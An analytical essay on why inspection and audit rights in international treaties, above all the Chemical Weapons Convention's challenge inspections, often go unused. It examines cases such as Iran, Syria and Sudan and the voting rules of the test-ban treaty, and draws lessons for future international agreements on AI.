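# Inspection and Audit Rights in International Agreements: Why They Often Go Unused, and What That Means for AI Agreements

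## What inspection rights are and how often they have been used

An inspection right is a term in an international agreement that allows one party, or a body acting for all the parties, to examine places, equipment or records that another party controls. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons contain such rights, and so do agreements on Antarctica, fisheries and civil aviation. These rights let governments check whether other governments keep their promises, but how often they are used varies widely. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces more than 300 times between 2011 and 2020. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives every member the right to demand an inspection of another member it suspects of cheating, but no member had done so by mid-2025. The difference matters now because several proposals for international agreements on advanced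 artificial intelligence (AI) borrow their inspection clauses from these older treaties.

### Kinds of inspection and audit

An on-site inspection is an examination of a place, its equipment or its records by people authorized by an agreement. The state that asks for the inspection is the requesting state, and the state that controls the site is the inspected state. Some treaties have the parties' own officials carry out inspections, while others set up an inspectorate, a standing body that employs and sends inspectors.

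How often an inspection right is used depends more on what triggers an inspection than on almost anything else in the clause. Routine inspections take place at sites the host has declared and require no suspicion of a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, relies mainly on routine inspections. In 1997 it carried out 2,499 inspections at 670 facilities, according to a collection of articles from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 1999). *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, gives a more recent figure of about 3,000 "verification activities" a year at more than 1,300 facilities, though these include more than inspections.

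A quota inspection is one that a party may carry out without giving a reason, up to a fixed number each year. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 a year.

A state can request a challenge inspection when it suspects another state of a breach, and the site may be one that the suspected state never declared. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a government that believed a rival was filling shells with nerve agent in an undeclared warehouse could ask for inspectors to go there. The IAEA's nearest equivalent is the special inspection, in which the agency itself seeks extra information or access when routine inspection does not settle a question, as it did in North Korea in 1993. This means no government has to make a formal accusation.

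An audit is a structured and usually periodic check of records, procedures and performance against agreed standards, and an audit right is the right to carry one out. For example, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, audits how well each member state supervises the safety of its airlines and airports.

Routine inspections closely resemble audits. In the UNIDIR collection, Rich Hooper, who managed the IAEA's reform of its safeguards in the 1990s, described those safeguards as a direct analogue of financial accounting. The operator of a nuclear plant reports every receipt and shipment of material, like credits and debits, and periodically takes a full inventory. Inspectors verify the inventory, and the verified figure becomes the opening balance for the next period. Hooper also pointed out a weakness that safeguards share with financial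 audits, which is that they can show that what a state has declared is correct but not that it is complete. A state can pass every check on its declared plants while running a secret one. Challenge and special inspections exist largely to close that gap, so their disuse matters even where routine inspections are common.

### From clause to result

An inspection clause produces a result only after seven steps: a concern arises, someone decides to request an inspection, any political body that can block the request lets it proceed, a team travels, the host gives access, the inspectors report, and the parties respond. A failure at any step is enough to leave the right unused or without effect.

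A concern must be based on information. Large powers can get it through national technical means, meaning their own satellites, sensors and intelligence. An inspectorate can look for anything odd in the declarations it receives. A small state may have neither source, in which case its right to accuse is worth little. Routine and quota inspections require neither a prior concern nor an accuser.

Asking is a diplomatic act with a diplomatic price, so states tend to try something milder first. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member seek clarification of another's conduct before anyone mentions inspectors, and that milder step is in use. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France joined other states in a clarification request in March 2026 and followed it up in May. (The OPCW is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the convention's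 inspectorate.)

Some treaties then put the request to a vote. Under a stop vote, the inspection goes ahead unless a stated majority votes against it, so an abstention helps the requesting state. Under an approval vote, it goes ahead only if a stated majority votes for it, so an abstention helps the inspected state.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to name the points of entry inspectors may use. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), 51 of the 193 members had not yet done so.

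When inspectors arrive, the host still controls their access and can refuse it. Treaties often provide for managed access, which lets inspectors answer their question while the host shields unrelated secrets.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, wrote in the same UNIDIR collection that an inspection can confirm that nothing irregular appears to be happening at one location at one time, but cannot show a state's overall compliance. Governments decide how to respond to a bad report. Hooper wrote that nuclear safeguards depend on three things: the agency's knowledge of a state's activities, its physical access to them, and other countries' willingness to act through the United Nations Security Council.

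### The record of use

The table sets eight rights side by side. They differ in what one "use" amounts to, so the last column gives the unit.

| Right | Who may trigger it | Is a vote needed? | Uses on record | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection, Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member state | Stop vote: three-quarters of the Executive Council can halt it | 0, from 1997 to July 2025 | Requests by states |
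| Special inspection, IAEA safeguards | The IAEA | Not in order to ask; the agency's Board can vote to press a state that resists | 2: Romania in 1992, by invitation, and North Korea in 1993, refused | Cases, whether or not inspectors got in |
| On-site inspection, Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Any member state | Approval vote: 30 of 51 Executive Council members | 0; the treaty is not in force | Inspections under the treaty |
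| Complaint, Biological Weapons Convention | Any member state, to the UN Security Council | Approval vote for an investigation, subject to veto | 1 complaint (Russia, 2022); 0 investigations | Complaints lodged, and investigations that followed |
| Quota inspection, New START | The United States or Russia, 18 a year each | No | 328, from February 2011 to spring 2020 | Inspections carried out, both sides together |
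| Antarctic Treaty inspection | Any state with a vote at the treaty's meetings | No | Dozens since 1963 | Inspection tours, which may each take in several stations |
| Fisheries boarding on the high seas | Authorised patrol vessels of states in a regional fisheries body | No | Roughly hundreds a year | Single vessels boarded, all regional bodies together |
| Aviation safety audit | ICAO | No | Nearly every member state at least once since 1999 | States audited |

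The figures for Antarctica, fisheries and aviation are order-of-magnitude estimates. They are not comparable with one another, because boarding a trawler takes a patrol crew part of a day, while an aviation audit examines a country's whole aviation administration.

The two best-documented rows also differ the most. The OPCW reported in July 2025 that no member had requested a challenge inspection, or an investigation of alleged use of chemical weapons, since the convention entered into force. The right therefore failed at the second of the seven steps, and the later steps were never reached. Under New START, each side conducted 18 inspections in 2011, the annual maximum, according to the US State Department's 2012 *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By spring 2020 the two sides had conducted 328 in total, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New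 START Treaty Is Working*. Nine full treaty years at 36 inspections a year come to 324, so the United States and Russia must have used nearly their whole allowance until the coronavirus pandemic halted travel.

In the table, the rights that parties use are those that require neither an accusation nor a vote. But the heavily used rights also concern declared sites, licensed vessels or cooperative administrations, while the unused ones concern suspected weapons programmes. Eight cases are too few to separate the effect of how a right is invoked from the effect of what is at stake.

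### What the Uppsala data cover

The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University maintains a larger database, though it is suited to a different question. It covers arms control agreements going back to 1817, and its second version holds 128 of them (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). In April 2026 the centre invited about 60 arms control professionals and students to spend two days using the data to look for lessons for AI, and several teams published their findings.

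Even in arms control, only a minority of agreements provide for inspection. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) sorts 128 agreements into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, someone with access rights confirms what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. At the third, states may only consult one another about concerns. Nearly 40% of the agreements are at the lowest level, which has no oversight.

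The part of the database that deals with inspectors lists 99 verification mechanisms from agreements that date from 1959 to 2015. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues sorted these by who does the checking. Seventy-eight are party-on-party, which means that the states inspect each other, and 21 are institutional, which means that an international body does the inspecting. Of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements, 58 are party-on-party. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk, while their Soviet counterparts did the same at a plant in Utah. Of the 38 mechanisms in agreements among many states, 53% are party-on-party, 26% belong to a body that the treaty created, and 21% belong to an existing outside body such as the IAEA.

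By contrast, institutions conduct nine of the 13 challenge mechanisms. Challenges account for nine of the 21 institutional mechanisms but four of the 78 party-on-party ones. Chennery and colleagues read this as a sign that institutional credibility matters in adversarial cases, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Both readings concern why negotiators drafted the clauses as they did. Together with the table above, the figures also imply that negotiators have given institutions a kind of inspection that states hardly ever request.

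The teams disagree about how many agreements the 99 mechanisms come from. Chennery and colleagues give 31, as do Wan, Miars and colleagues in *Trust but Quantify*. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give 33 for the same mechanisms and years, and none of the three teams explains the difference. Thirty-one is better supported because two teams give it, but the correct number remains uncertain. The difference doesn't affect the percentages above, which are shares of mechanisms, and either number is about a quarter of the 128 agreements.

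A more serious limit is that the database records only what treaties provide. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes it as a system for classifying agreements and their content in detail. An inspection clause therefore gets the same entry whether the parties use it every month or never.

Wan and colleagues used the data to build a verification score from 0 to 100. It combines six features of the treaty text, including the depth of access and whether inspections start automatically, but does not reflect how often inspections take place. New START scores 56.84, the second-highest value they report, and its score did not change when inspections stopped in 2020. The Antarctic Treaty scores 17.35, close to the bottom, although states have inspected one another's stations there for six decades. The data therefore cannot show which clauses work.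 They also leave out fisheries and aviation, where much of the routine inspection takes place.

### Four meanings of "unused"

A zero in a column of uses can come about in at least four ways, and each would call for a different remedy.

The right may not have been needed, either because no party broke the rules or because a phone call settled any question that came up. ElBaradei argued in 1999 that inspectors who visit a plant regularly learn what is normal there, notice anything unusual early and can seek clarification "at a low threshold". If so, a good routine system should leave little need for special inspections. This is the hardest of the four meanings to confirm, because neither a suspicion that never arose nor a breach that nobody noticed leaves a record.

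An inspection right may go unused because something else has replaced it. This is a large part of why no challenge inspection has taken place under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Meanwhile, the OPCW has run missions in Syria and, on an ad hoc basis, in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In Syria it created a Fact-Finding Mission to investigate reported chemical attacks and a Declaration Assessment Team to examine gaps in what the government had declared. The convention did not specifically foresee either body, as the organisation's former director-general Ahmet Üzümcü wrote in his foreword to Trapp and Tang (2021), in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*. The lack of challenge inspections therefore does not mean the OPCW was inactive. But these missions are only a partial replacement, because when a government invites experts to examine a poisoning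 on its own soil, they get no access to the laboratory of the state it suspects.

In other cases, someone blocks the use of the right. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its nuclear sites, complaining about reciprocal access. According to the Arms Control Association (2023), the United States called the refusal noncompliance in its annual report to Congress on the treaty. Inspections had still not resumed when the association urged Russia to relent in February 2023. A state may also never request an inspection because it expects to lose the vote or be refused entry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues claim that states don't invoke challenge inspections when the violator has a great power's backing. The claim is plausible, but it cannot come from their dataset, which doesn't record requests made or withheld.

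Finally, the right may not yet be in force. The test-ban treaty opened for signature thirty years ago, but its inspection clause still binds nobody, so the lack of inspections under it is not evidence about whether states would use the right.

An inspection right can be fully used for years and then go unused for more than one reason. New START's inspections ran at full quota for nine years and stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. From August 2022, Russia refused to let them restart. When the treaty expired without a successor in February 2026, the total was still 328 inspections, unchanged since spring 2020.

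## Deciding to accuse: chemical weapons challenge inspections

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so no council has blocked one and no host has refused one. Governments have nonetheless accused each other of breaking the convention many times since 1997, and every accuser could have demanded an inspection. Instead, some imposed sanctions, others sent written questions, and in 2018 three fired missiles.

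### What Article IX allows

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* provides three ways to deal with a suspicion. The mildest is for two states to settle the matter between themselves. A state that receives a question about its compliance must answer within 10 days with enough information to resolve the doubt. The two states may also agree to an inspection without involving the OPCW.

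A state can instead take its question to the Executive Council, the OPCW's 41-member governing committee. The Director-General, who heads the organisation, forwards the question within 24 hours, and the suspected state again has 10 days to reply. If the reply is inadequate, the Council can seek a fuller one and have a group of experts study all the available information, but the experts gain no right to enter a building. A state that still has doubts after 60 days may ask for a special session of all member states.

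The third way is the challenge inspection, which a member can request for any facility or location on another member's territory or under its control. The request must name the state to be inspected, the point of entry, the site, the suspected breach and an observer from the requesting state. It goes to the Director-General and the Council at the same time, and the Council has 12 hours to vote to stop the inspection. The inspected state must give access within the requested site, subject to managed access. Afterwards the Council considers whether a breach occurred and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If it did, the Council may consider charging it for some of the cost.

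Article IX sets no standard of proof. The requesting state must supply "all appropriate information" to support its concern and must refrain from unfounded requests, but the article defines neither phrase. In *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Tucker (2002) reports that a group of experts who reviewed the clause interpreted it to mean that a request can fall far short of an airtight case and that the requesting state need not reveal its sources.

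Members disagree about whether a state must try consultation before it requests a challenge inspection. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that China, Iran and Russia have held that a state must exhaust every form of consultation first. The European Union replies that the negotiators replaced "shall" with "should, whenever possible" in the relevant paragraph. The text favours the European reading, since the same paragraph opens by preserving the right to request a challenge inspection. Still, a government that skips consultation can expect other members to argue about procedure before they discuss chemical weapons.

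No member has yet requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW (2025) recorded no requests in its annual report on 2024, and press accounts of the organisation's November 2026 conference mention requests for clarification about Sudan but no challenge inspection. At their review conferences in 2003 and 2008, members told the inspectorate to maintain "a high standard of readiness", and in 2024 its staff were still training for challenge inspections by practising negotiation, evidence handling and witness interviews.

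### The 2002 workshop

By 2002, five years into the convention, some officials had begun to worry that the unused right to request a challenge inspection was losing credibility. That May, Jonathan Tucker, who worked on chemical and biological weapons at the Monterey Institute's Center for Nonproliferation Studies, brought 28 experts from eight countries to Washington for a three-day meeting. They came from defence and foreign ministries, the OPCW, the chemical industry and universities. They spoke off the record, so Tucker's summary does not attribute opinions by name.

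The group worked through a fictional case. An American paediatrician returns from a country with a hostile past and reports that a worker at a state chemical complex, whose name she doesn't know, told her a plant there was making "gas warfare agents". American intelligence has also intercepted a telephone call in which two plant managers argue about a shortage of chemicals for a defence ministry order. One of the chemicals is an ingredient of nerve agent. Infrared images show unusual night-time activity at the complex, and none of its plants has been declared to the OPCW. The US president decides to request an inspection. The participants discussed each stage from that decision to the Council's review of the inspectors' report.

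Participants concluded that, with no fixed threshold of evidence, a government would decide on political grounds. They were also concerned about exposing intelligence, because all three clues in the fictional case come from sources that Washington would want to protect. They assumed that whatever the Council heard would reach its members' capitals and probably leak, so they advised a requesting state to build its public case on press reports and other open sources as far as possible. But inspectors need to know which building to look in, so the requesting state would have to give them details privately, either directly or through its observer. This arrangement works only if the state trusts the inspectors with the secrets it is keeping from the Council.

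Deciding whether to consult first posed a similar dilemma. Many governments would take an inspection request made without prior private talks as a "slap in the face", but such talks would warn a violator to clear out the evidence. The participants thought states should consult over minor matters but go straight to an inspection when they had evidence of something as serious as weapons production.

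They also expected the first inspection to disappoint. A guilty government would probably refuse to open a building full of chemical shells, since refusal would harm it less than discovery. Inspectors were more likely to find discrepancies (a "whiff of cordite", in the summary's phrase) than weapons. The group therefore recommended that the requesting state explain from the outset that it wanted to clarify a concern, and that a failure to find proof would not clear the suspect. This advice is logically sound but awkward to follow, because a government that announces beforehand that a clean report won't settle the matter invites the charge that it only wanted to accuse.

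Each year without a request had made all this harder. OPCW inspectors had carried out hundreds of routine inspections by 2002, and the participants thought that nobody could still describe a challenge inspection as a normal part of the system. After five years without one, people also expected that the first would have to find a violation. The group agreed that one or two a year would be desirable and that the first was "long overdue", but it found no easy way to begin. A request made only to exercise the mechanism would look trivial, and the summary warns that a request without a real foundation could do as much damage as having no inspections. Some participants wanted to lower the political and evidentiary bar for requests, but they expected many members to object.

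Later writers often cite the fear of a retaliatory request, which appears in Tucker's introduction but not in the summary of the discussion. Masahiko Asada, an international lawyer at Kyoto University, developed the point in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a collection edited by Thakur and Haru (2006). He argued that the United States had a particular reason to worry, because its 1998 law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, while the convention contains no right of refusal. A rival could therefore ask to inspect an American base and force the United States to either open the base or break the treaty. Asada also thought the public might mistake a clean report for proof of innocence, which would make it harder for the United States to justify acting alone against a state it still suspected.

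Members disagreed about whether to make challenge inspections more routine. Britain wanted this, but India answered that nobody could seriously treat entering another's house as a casual activity.

Neither the workshop nor Asada's chapter is direct evidence of why any government chose not to request a challenge inspection. The workshop's participants were predicting how governments would behave, and they came only from North America, Western Europe and South Africa. None represented a country that the United States was then accusing. The accusations that governments actually made are better evidence.

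### Iran

The United States accused Iran for years without requesting an inspection. Greengarden cites a public American allegation from 2000 that Iran held several thousand tonnes of chemical agent. In January 2002 John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that challenge inspections might sometimes be the best way to resolve such concerns. At the convention's first review conference the following year, the American delegation said that Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents and had made some nerve agents. It also named Sudan as a concern, but did not request an inspection in either country.

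Iran's response fits the retaliation theory. Its delegates denied the charge and, in the same debate, accused the United States of violating the convention, partly through its implementing law. But Iran did not request an inspection either, so the episode does not show that a formal US request would have led Iran to make one. Greengarden reports another explanation, from Tucker, who thought Washington may have been unwilling to disclose the intelligence behind its claims. The two explanations are compatible, and both are inferences by people outside the government.

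Negotiators designed challenge inspections to uncover exactly what Iran was accused of, which was keeping hidden stocks of chemical weapons while not using them on a battlefield. The United States said it believed the stocks existed, so it can't have held back for lack of suspicion. The case of Iran is therefore one of the clearest examples of a state choosing not to request an inspection.

Cuba, a smaller power, also made an accusation without requesting an inspection. It accused the United States of breaking the convention at the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Asada pointed out that Cuba could have requested an inspection of the base and, as host, would then have had to help the inspectors. Cuba also had far less satellite intelligence to protect than the United States. The accusation may have been only rhetoric.

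### Syria after Douma

On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine on an apartment building in Douma, a rebel-held town in Syria, and killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to the Syrian government's chemical weapons programme. Of these, 76 struck the Barzah research centre outside Damascus.

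Greengarden discusses a question from Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International, who asked why the three governments didn't send inspectors if they knew enough to identify these buildings. The governments could certainly have named a site, and they had little need to expose secret sources because victims and witnesses had filled social media with videos. To address the fear of retaliation, Greengarden proposes that several states make the request jointly so that none stands alone.

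The risk of finding nothing was harder to avoid. The Council had already ordered OPCW inspectors to visit Barzah twice a year. Their two most recent visits, the later one in November 2017, had found no chemicals on the convention's control lists and no activity inconsistent with the convention. Greengarden suspects that Syria had used its advance warning to clean up the site. The government learned on 19 January 2017 that the first team was coming, postponed the visit on security grounds, and let the inspectors in on 25 February. They did not see every area. A search for listed chemicals would also have missed chlorine, which has ordinary industrial uses and is not on the lists. A challenge team would have given hours of notice instead of weeks. But a third clean report would have badly embarrassed the three governments, and Syria might have refused entry.

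The three governments also believed they already knew what had happened, and they wanted to punish it and keep it from happening again, which no inspection could do. Inspections help governments establish a fact or persuade others of it, and in April 2018 neither seems to have been their priority.

### Navalny and Ukraine

Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition politician, fell ill on a flight in Russia in August 2020 and was later treated in Berlin. Germany asked the OPCW for technical help, and laboratory tests of his samples pointed to a Novichok nerve agent. Western governments and Russia then exchanged formal questions under Article IX, but they argued over the evidence and did not agree on what had happened. Nobody asked for inspectors to enter a Russian laboratory, which was the only way to test whether Russia was still making the agent.

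Ukraine has had less reason than most states to avoid offending the country it accuses. In 2025 it asked the OPCW to move towards an independent mechanism that could gather evidence of Russian chemical attacks and identify the people responsible, according to *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*, a Reuters report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat. Dutch military intelligence had linked at least three Ukrainian deaths to chemical weapons. More than 2,500 wounded people had reported symptoms to the Ukrainian health authorities. Russia denies the attacks and has made similar accusations against Ukraine.

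A simple explanation for why Ukraine didn't request a challenge inspection is that it wanted investigators who could name those responsible for attacks along a front line hundreds of miles long. Inspecting one site would not have achieved that, and an inspection inside Russia would have required the Russian government's cooperation. Concern for good relations cannot explain the decision, because Ukraine was already at war with Russia. A need to keep intelligence secret is also a less likely explanation, because allied intelligence agencies had made their findings public.

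### Sudan

The Sudanese case has gone further through Article IX. In January 2025 *The New York Times* reported that American officials had concluded that Sudan's army used chemical weapons at least twice in 2024 against the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group it is fighting. The US government announced a formal finding that spring and imposed sanctions, then imposed a second round in the summer of 2026. Sudan denies the charge.

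In July 2026 the American delegation told the Executive Council that Sudan must give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access, as reported in The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). The delegation did not request a challenge inspection, which would have sent inspectors to Sudan. It was in effect asking Sudan to volunteer something close to what any member can demand under Article IX, though it also wanted more than access to a single site, including a full declaration of weapons and facilities.

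Flatoff (2026) reports in *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* that a Sudanese national committee told the Council's July session it had found no evidence for the allegations at the places it examined. The United States replied that a domestic committee was no substitute for independent verification.

The United States and Sudan disagree about whether American experts have been to Sudan. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan says U.S. ignored offer to verify chemical weapons allegations* (2026) quotes the Sudanese foreign ministry saying that Washington never answered an invitation to send them. Yet a month earlier, Sudan's envoy to the United Nations had told the Security Council that an American team had visited four sites and taken samples. The United States told the OPCW that it had sent no investigators. A challenge inspection would at least have produced a written report, which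 the Director-General must send to every member.

By October the Council was handling Sudan under the clarification procedure in paragraph 4 of Article IX, according to a European Union statement in Lebanon24's *ملف كيماوي السودان أصبح قضية قائمة*. In November the Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, complained that nobody had given her staff detailed information about the allegations, and she urged members to share what they had, in confidence if necessary. The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026) reports her remarks as a criticism of the lack of disclosure, while *Aucune preuve documentée à l'appui des accusations contre le pays* (2026), from Sudan's state news agency SUNA, presents them as confirmation that no state had supplied documented evidence. The 2002 workshop treated the exposure of intelligence as a drawback of requesting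 an inspection. In Sudan's case, withholding intelligence has had a drawback too, because it has let the accused government cite the lack of disclosure in its own defence.

Secrecy has become a weaker excuse since September 2026, when *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published photographs, videos and messages that described how the army developed chemical weapons, tested bombs in the desert and built a secret stockpile. The workshop wanted requesting states to have this kind of open material. Other public evidence is less firm. A team of former OPCW officials interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi and found their accounts of toxic exposure credible, but could not conclude that chemical weapons were the cause because of gaps in the evidence, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026). Two of the former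 officials called on the OPCW and its members to investigate.

The United States may be holding back for the reason Asada described in 2006. It has already judged Sudan guilty and imposed sanctions on that basis, so a clean inspection report could only weaken its position. The war also makes any visit dangerous. But these reasons don't explain why other members haven't requested an inspection. allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026) reports that Britain, once the leading advocate of regular challenge inspections, used the November conference to call for a thorough and credible national investigation by Sudan itself. Sudan lost its Council seat when African states left it out of their new group of members, but it has not had to admit an inspector.

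### What states have used instead

Members have found several other ways to investigate, and in some respects these work better than a challenge inspection. The table compares them.

| Tool | What it can do that a challenge inspection cannot | What a challenge inspection can do that it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral consultation, or clarification through the Council | Resolve a doubt on paper, without sending a team | Put inspectors on the site instead of relying on the suspected state's own account |
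| Fact-Finding Mission in Syria | Gather samples and testimony about many attacks, over years | Demand entry to a suspected factory or store far from any attack |
| Investigation and Identification Team in Syria | Name who carried out a particular attack | Search for weapons that nobody has used yet |
| Technical assistance visit | Help a state examine an incident on its own territory, without an accusation | Reach a site that the suspected state controls |

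The OPCW has settled many lesser problems quietly. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes cases in which the OPCW brought members back into compliance through informal clarification, technical help or a Council decision with specific targets. Trapp judged that the system worked well until the use of sarin and chlorine in Syria divided the organisation.

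The secretariat set up the Fact-Finding Mission in Syria in 2014. Greengarden thinks it probably did so because the convention's procedure for alleged use would have required a request from Syria, whose own forces were the main suspects. After the attack in Douma, the mission took environmental and medical samples and interviewed witnesses and casualties. Security problems and a hostile crowd kept it out of the town until almost a week after it arrived in the country. It later concluded that the attackers had used a chemical containing reactive chlorine, but its mandate did not allow it to identify them.

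A June 2018 decision by the OPCW's members led to the Investigation and Identification Team, which can assign responsibility for chemical attacks. It has found that both Syrian government forces and Islamic State militants used chemical weapons. Trapp reports a growing controversy over whether such investigations are wise or even lawful, so this alternative is politically difficult too. Members must also agree to create a new body for each conflict, whereas each member already has the right to request a challenge inspection.

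A technical assistance visit is easier to arrange because the host wants it. In 2024 Ukraine asked for one after an incident in its Dnipropetrovsk region. Ukraine handed over documents, digital files and samples that its own people had collected. Two laboratories found that the samples contained CS, a riot-control agent that the convention bans as a method of warfare. The visit did not establish who had released it.

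These substitutes take up much of the inspectorate's time. According to OPCW figures for 2024, non-routine missions accounted for 820 of its 3,530 inspector days, or nearly a quarter. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* notes that OPCW investigations proved that Syria had used chemical weapons on several occasions since 2014, but that a decade of effort failed to bring the country into compliance. The turning point came in 2025, when a new government promised to help dismantle what remained of the programme. It is doubtful that a challenge inspection would have found what remained any earlier, since the old government had every reason to obstruct it.

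### Hidden production and battlefield use

One can reasonably object to counting all these cases as avoidance, because a challenge inspection is good for finding out what goes on inside a particular building. After a chemical attack, the evidence is in craters, clothing, blood samples and survivors' memories, often in the middle of a war, and chlorine disperses quickly. Victims usually want to know who attacked them, which a visit to a factory may not reveal. Greengarden, who wants governments to use challenge inspections, describes them as a forward-looking tool aimed at the places where a state makes and stores chemical weapons.

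On this view, Ukraine's decision not to request a challenge inspection is weak evidence that states are afraid to ask for one. The Navalny case is also weak evidence, at least regarding the poisoning itself. Douma is mixed evidence, because the attack involved the use of chemical weapons, but the missiles struck research and storage sites that inspectors could have visited.

The objection holds only in part, because paragraph 19 of the convention's Article IX provides for challenge inspections in cases of alleged use, under separate procedures written for that purpose. States have not used that option either. The Fact-Finding Mission did much the same work in Syria, which explains why no state requested a challenge inspection there, but Ukraine and Sudan had no such standing mission when the allegations arose.

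That leaves Iran and Sudan as the best evidence of avoidance. In both cases, the accusers alleged hidden stocks and had a right to send inspectors but chose not to, although in Sudan the detailed public evidence of a stockpile dates only from September 2026. Two cases with the same leading accuser are weak evidence for a general rule about states, and suspicions that governments raised and settled in private would not appear in the record. Both cases are consistent with the workshop on one point. Washington was willing to accuse both countries in public but not to hand the question to inspectors whose answer it could not control.

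## Votes that can stop an inspection: the nuclear test ban and biological weapons treaties

If the United States had requested an inspection in Iran or Sudan, the OPCW's Executive Council could still have voted to stop it. The treaties on nuclear tests and biological weapons also let a political body decide whether to investigate an accusation, but under those treaties the investigation goes ahead only if the accuser wins the vote.

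### Stop votes and approval votes

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a three-quarters majority of the council (31 of its 41 members) can stop a challenge inspection, but only if those members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state may take part in the decision.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Any member may request an inspection to find out whether one has taken place, but the inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council vote in favour within 96 hours. The text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), does not require members who vote no to call the request abusive. The two states in dispute may speak but not vote.

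Suppose one council member asks for an inspection of another, so neither can vote. The table shows what happens under each rule if one of the remaining members abstains.

| | Chemical stop vote | Test-ban approval vote |
|---|---|---|
| Members who can vote | 39 of 41 | 49 of 51 |
| Votes that decide the matter | 31 against | 30 in favour |
| How members first plan to vote | 31 against, 8 in favour: no inspection | 30 in favour, 19 against: inspection |
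| One member of the larger group abstains instead | 30 against, 8 in favour: inspection | 29 in favour, 19 against: no inspection |

The difference is largest when most members abstain. If ten members support the request, ten oppose it and the rest abstain, the chemical weapons inspection goes ahead because its opponents are 21 votes short of blocking it, while the test-ban inspection fails because its supporters are 20 votes short of approving it.

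Test-ban inspectors must send the Council a progress report within 25 days. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all Council members (26) votes within 72 hours to end it. Drilling for radioactive samples needs a separate majority in favour, as does extending the inspection beyond 60 days. The first vote, which needs 30 members in favour, is therefore the hardest for the requesting state to win.

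### How the test ban got its approval vote

The United States and the Soviet Union had already failed once to agree on inspections for a full test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites, but each visit would also be an opportunity to spy. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than scientific results. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise of five inspections might not have produced a ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

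Negotiators took up the problem again in Geneva in the 1990s, and on-site inspection was the last issue they settled. ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a report by a disarmament group that followed the talks, describes two camps. The United States and most Western delegations wanted inspections to go ahead unless the Council voted to stop them, which negotiators called a "red light", because evidence of an explosion fades quickly. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel feared that rivals would use inspections to harass them or spy on military sites. They wanted a "green light", which would require two thirds or three quarters of the Council to vote in favour. The Americans replied that this would cause politicking and delay while the evidence disappeared.

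The camps also disagreed about what evidence could support a request. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude national technical means, which only a few states possess, and Pakistan's foreign minister cited his country's "historical experience of undue harassment". The Clinton administration called the issue a treaty breaker because it expected the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to oppose ratification unless they could use their own data. The Americans won, and a request may rely on the treaty's international monitoring network, national technical means or both. According to ACRONYM, China then focused on getting a stricter vote. The approval vote was thus partly a concession in return for allowing American intelligence as evidence.

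Australia had proposed linking the two questions. Under its draft, a request based on the international network would go ahead unless two thirds of the Council voted against it, while a request based only on national intelligence would need two thirds in favour. This would have eased the fear of selective intelligence without slowing requests based on data every member could check. Iran proposed admitting only the network's data and requiring a three-quarters vote to stop the first phase of an inspection. Both drafts required a two-thirds vote to approve more intrusive work.

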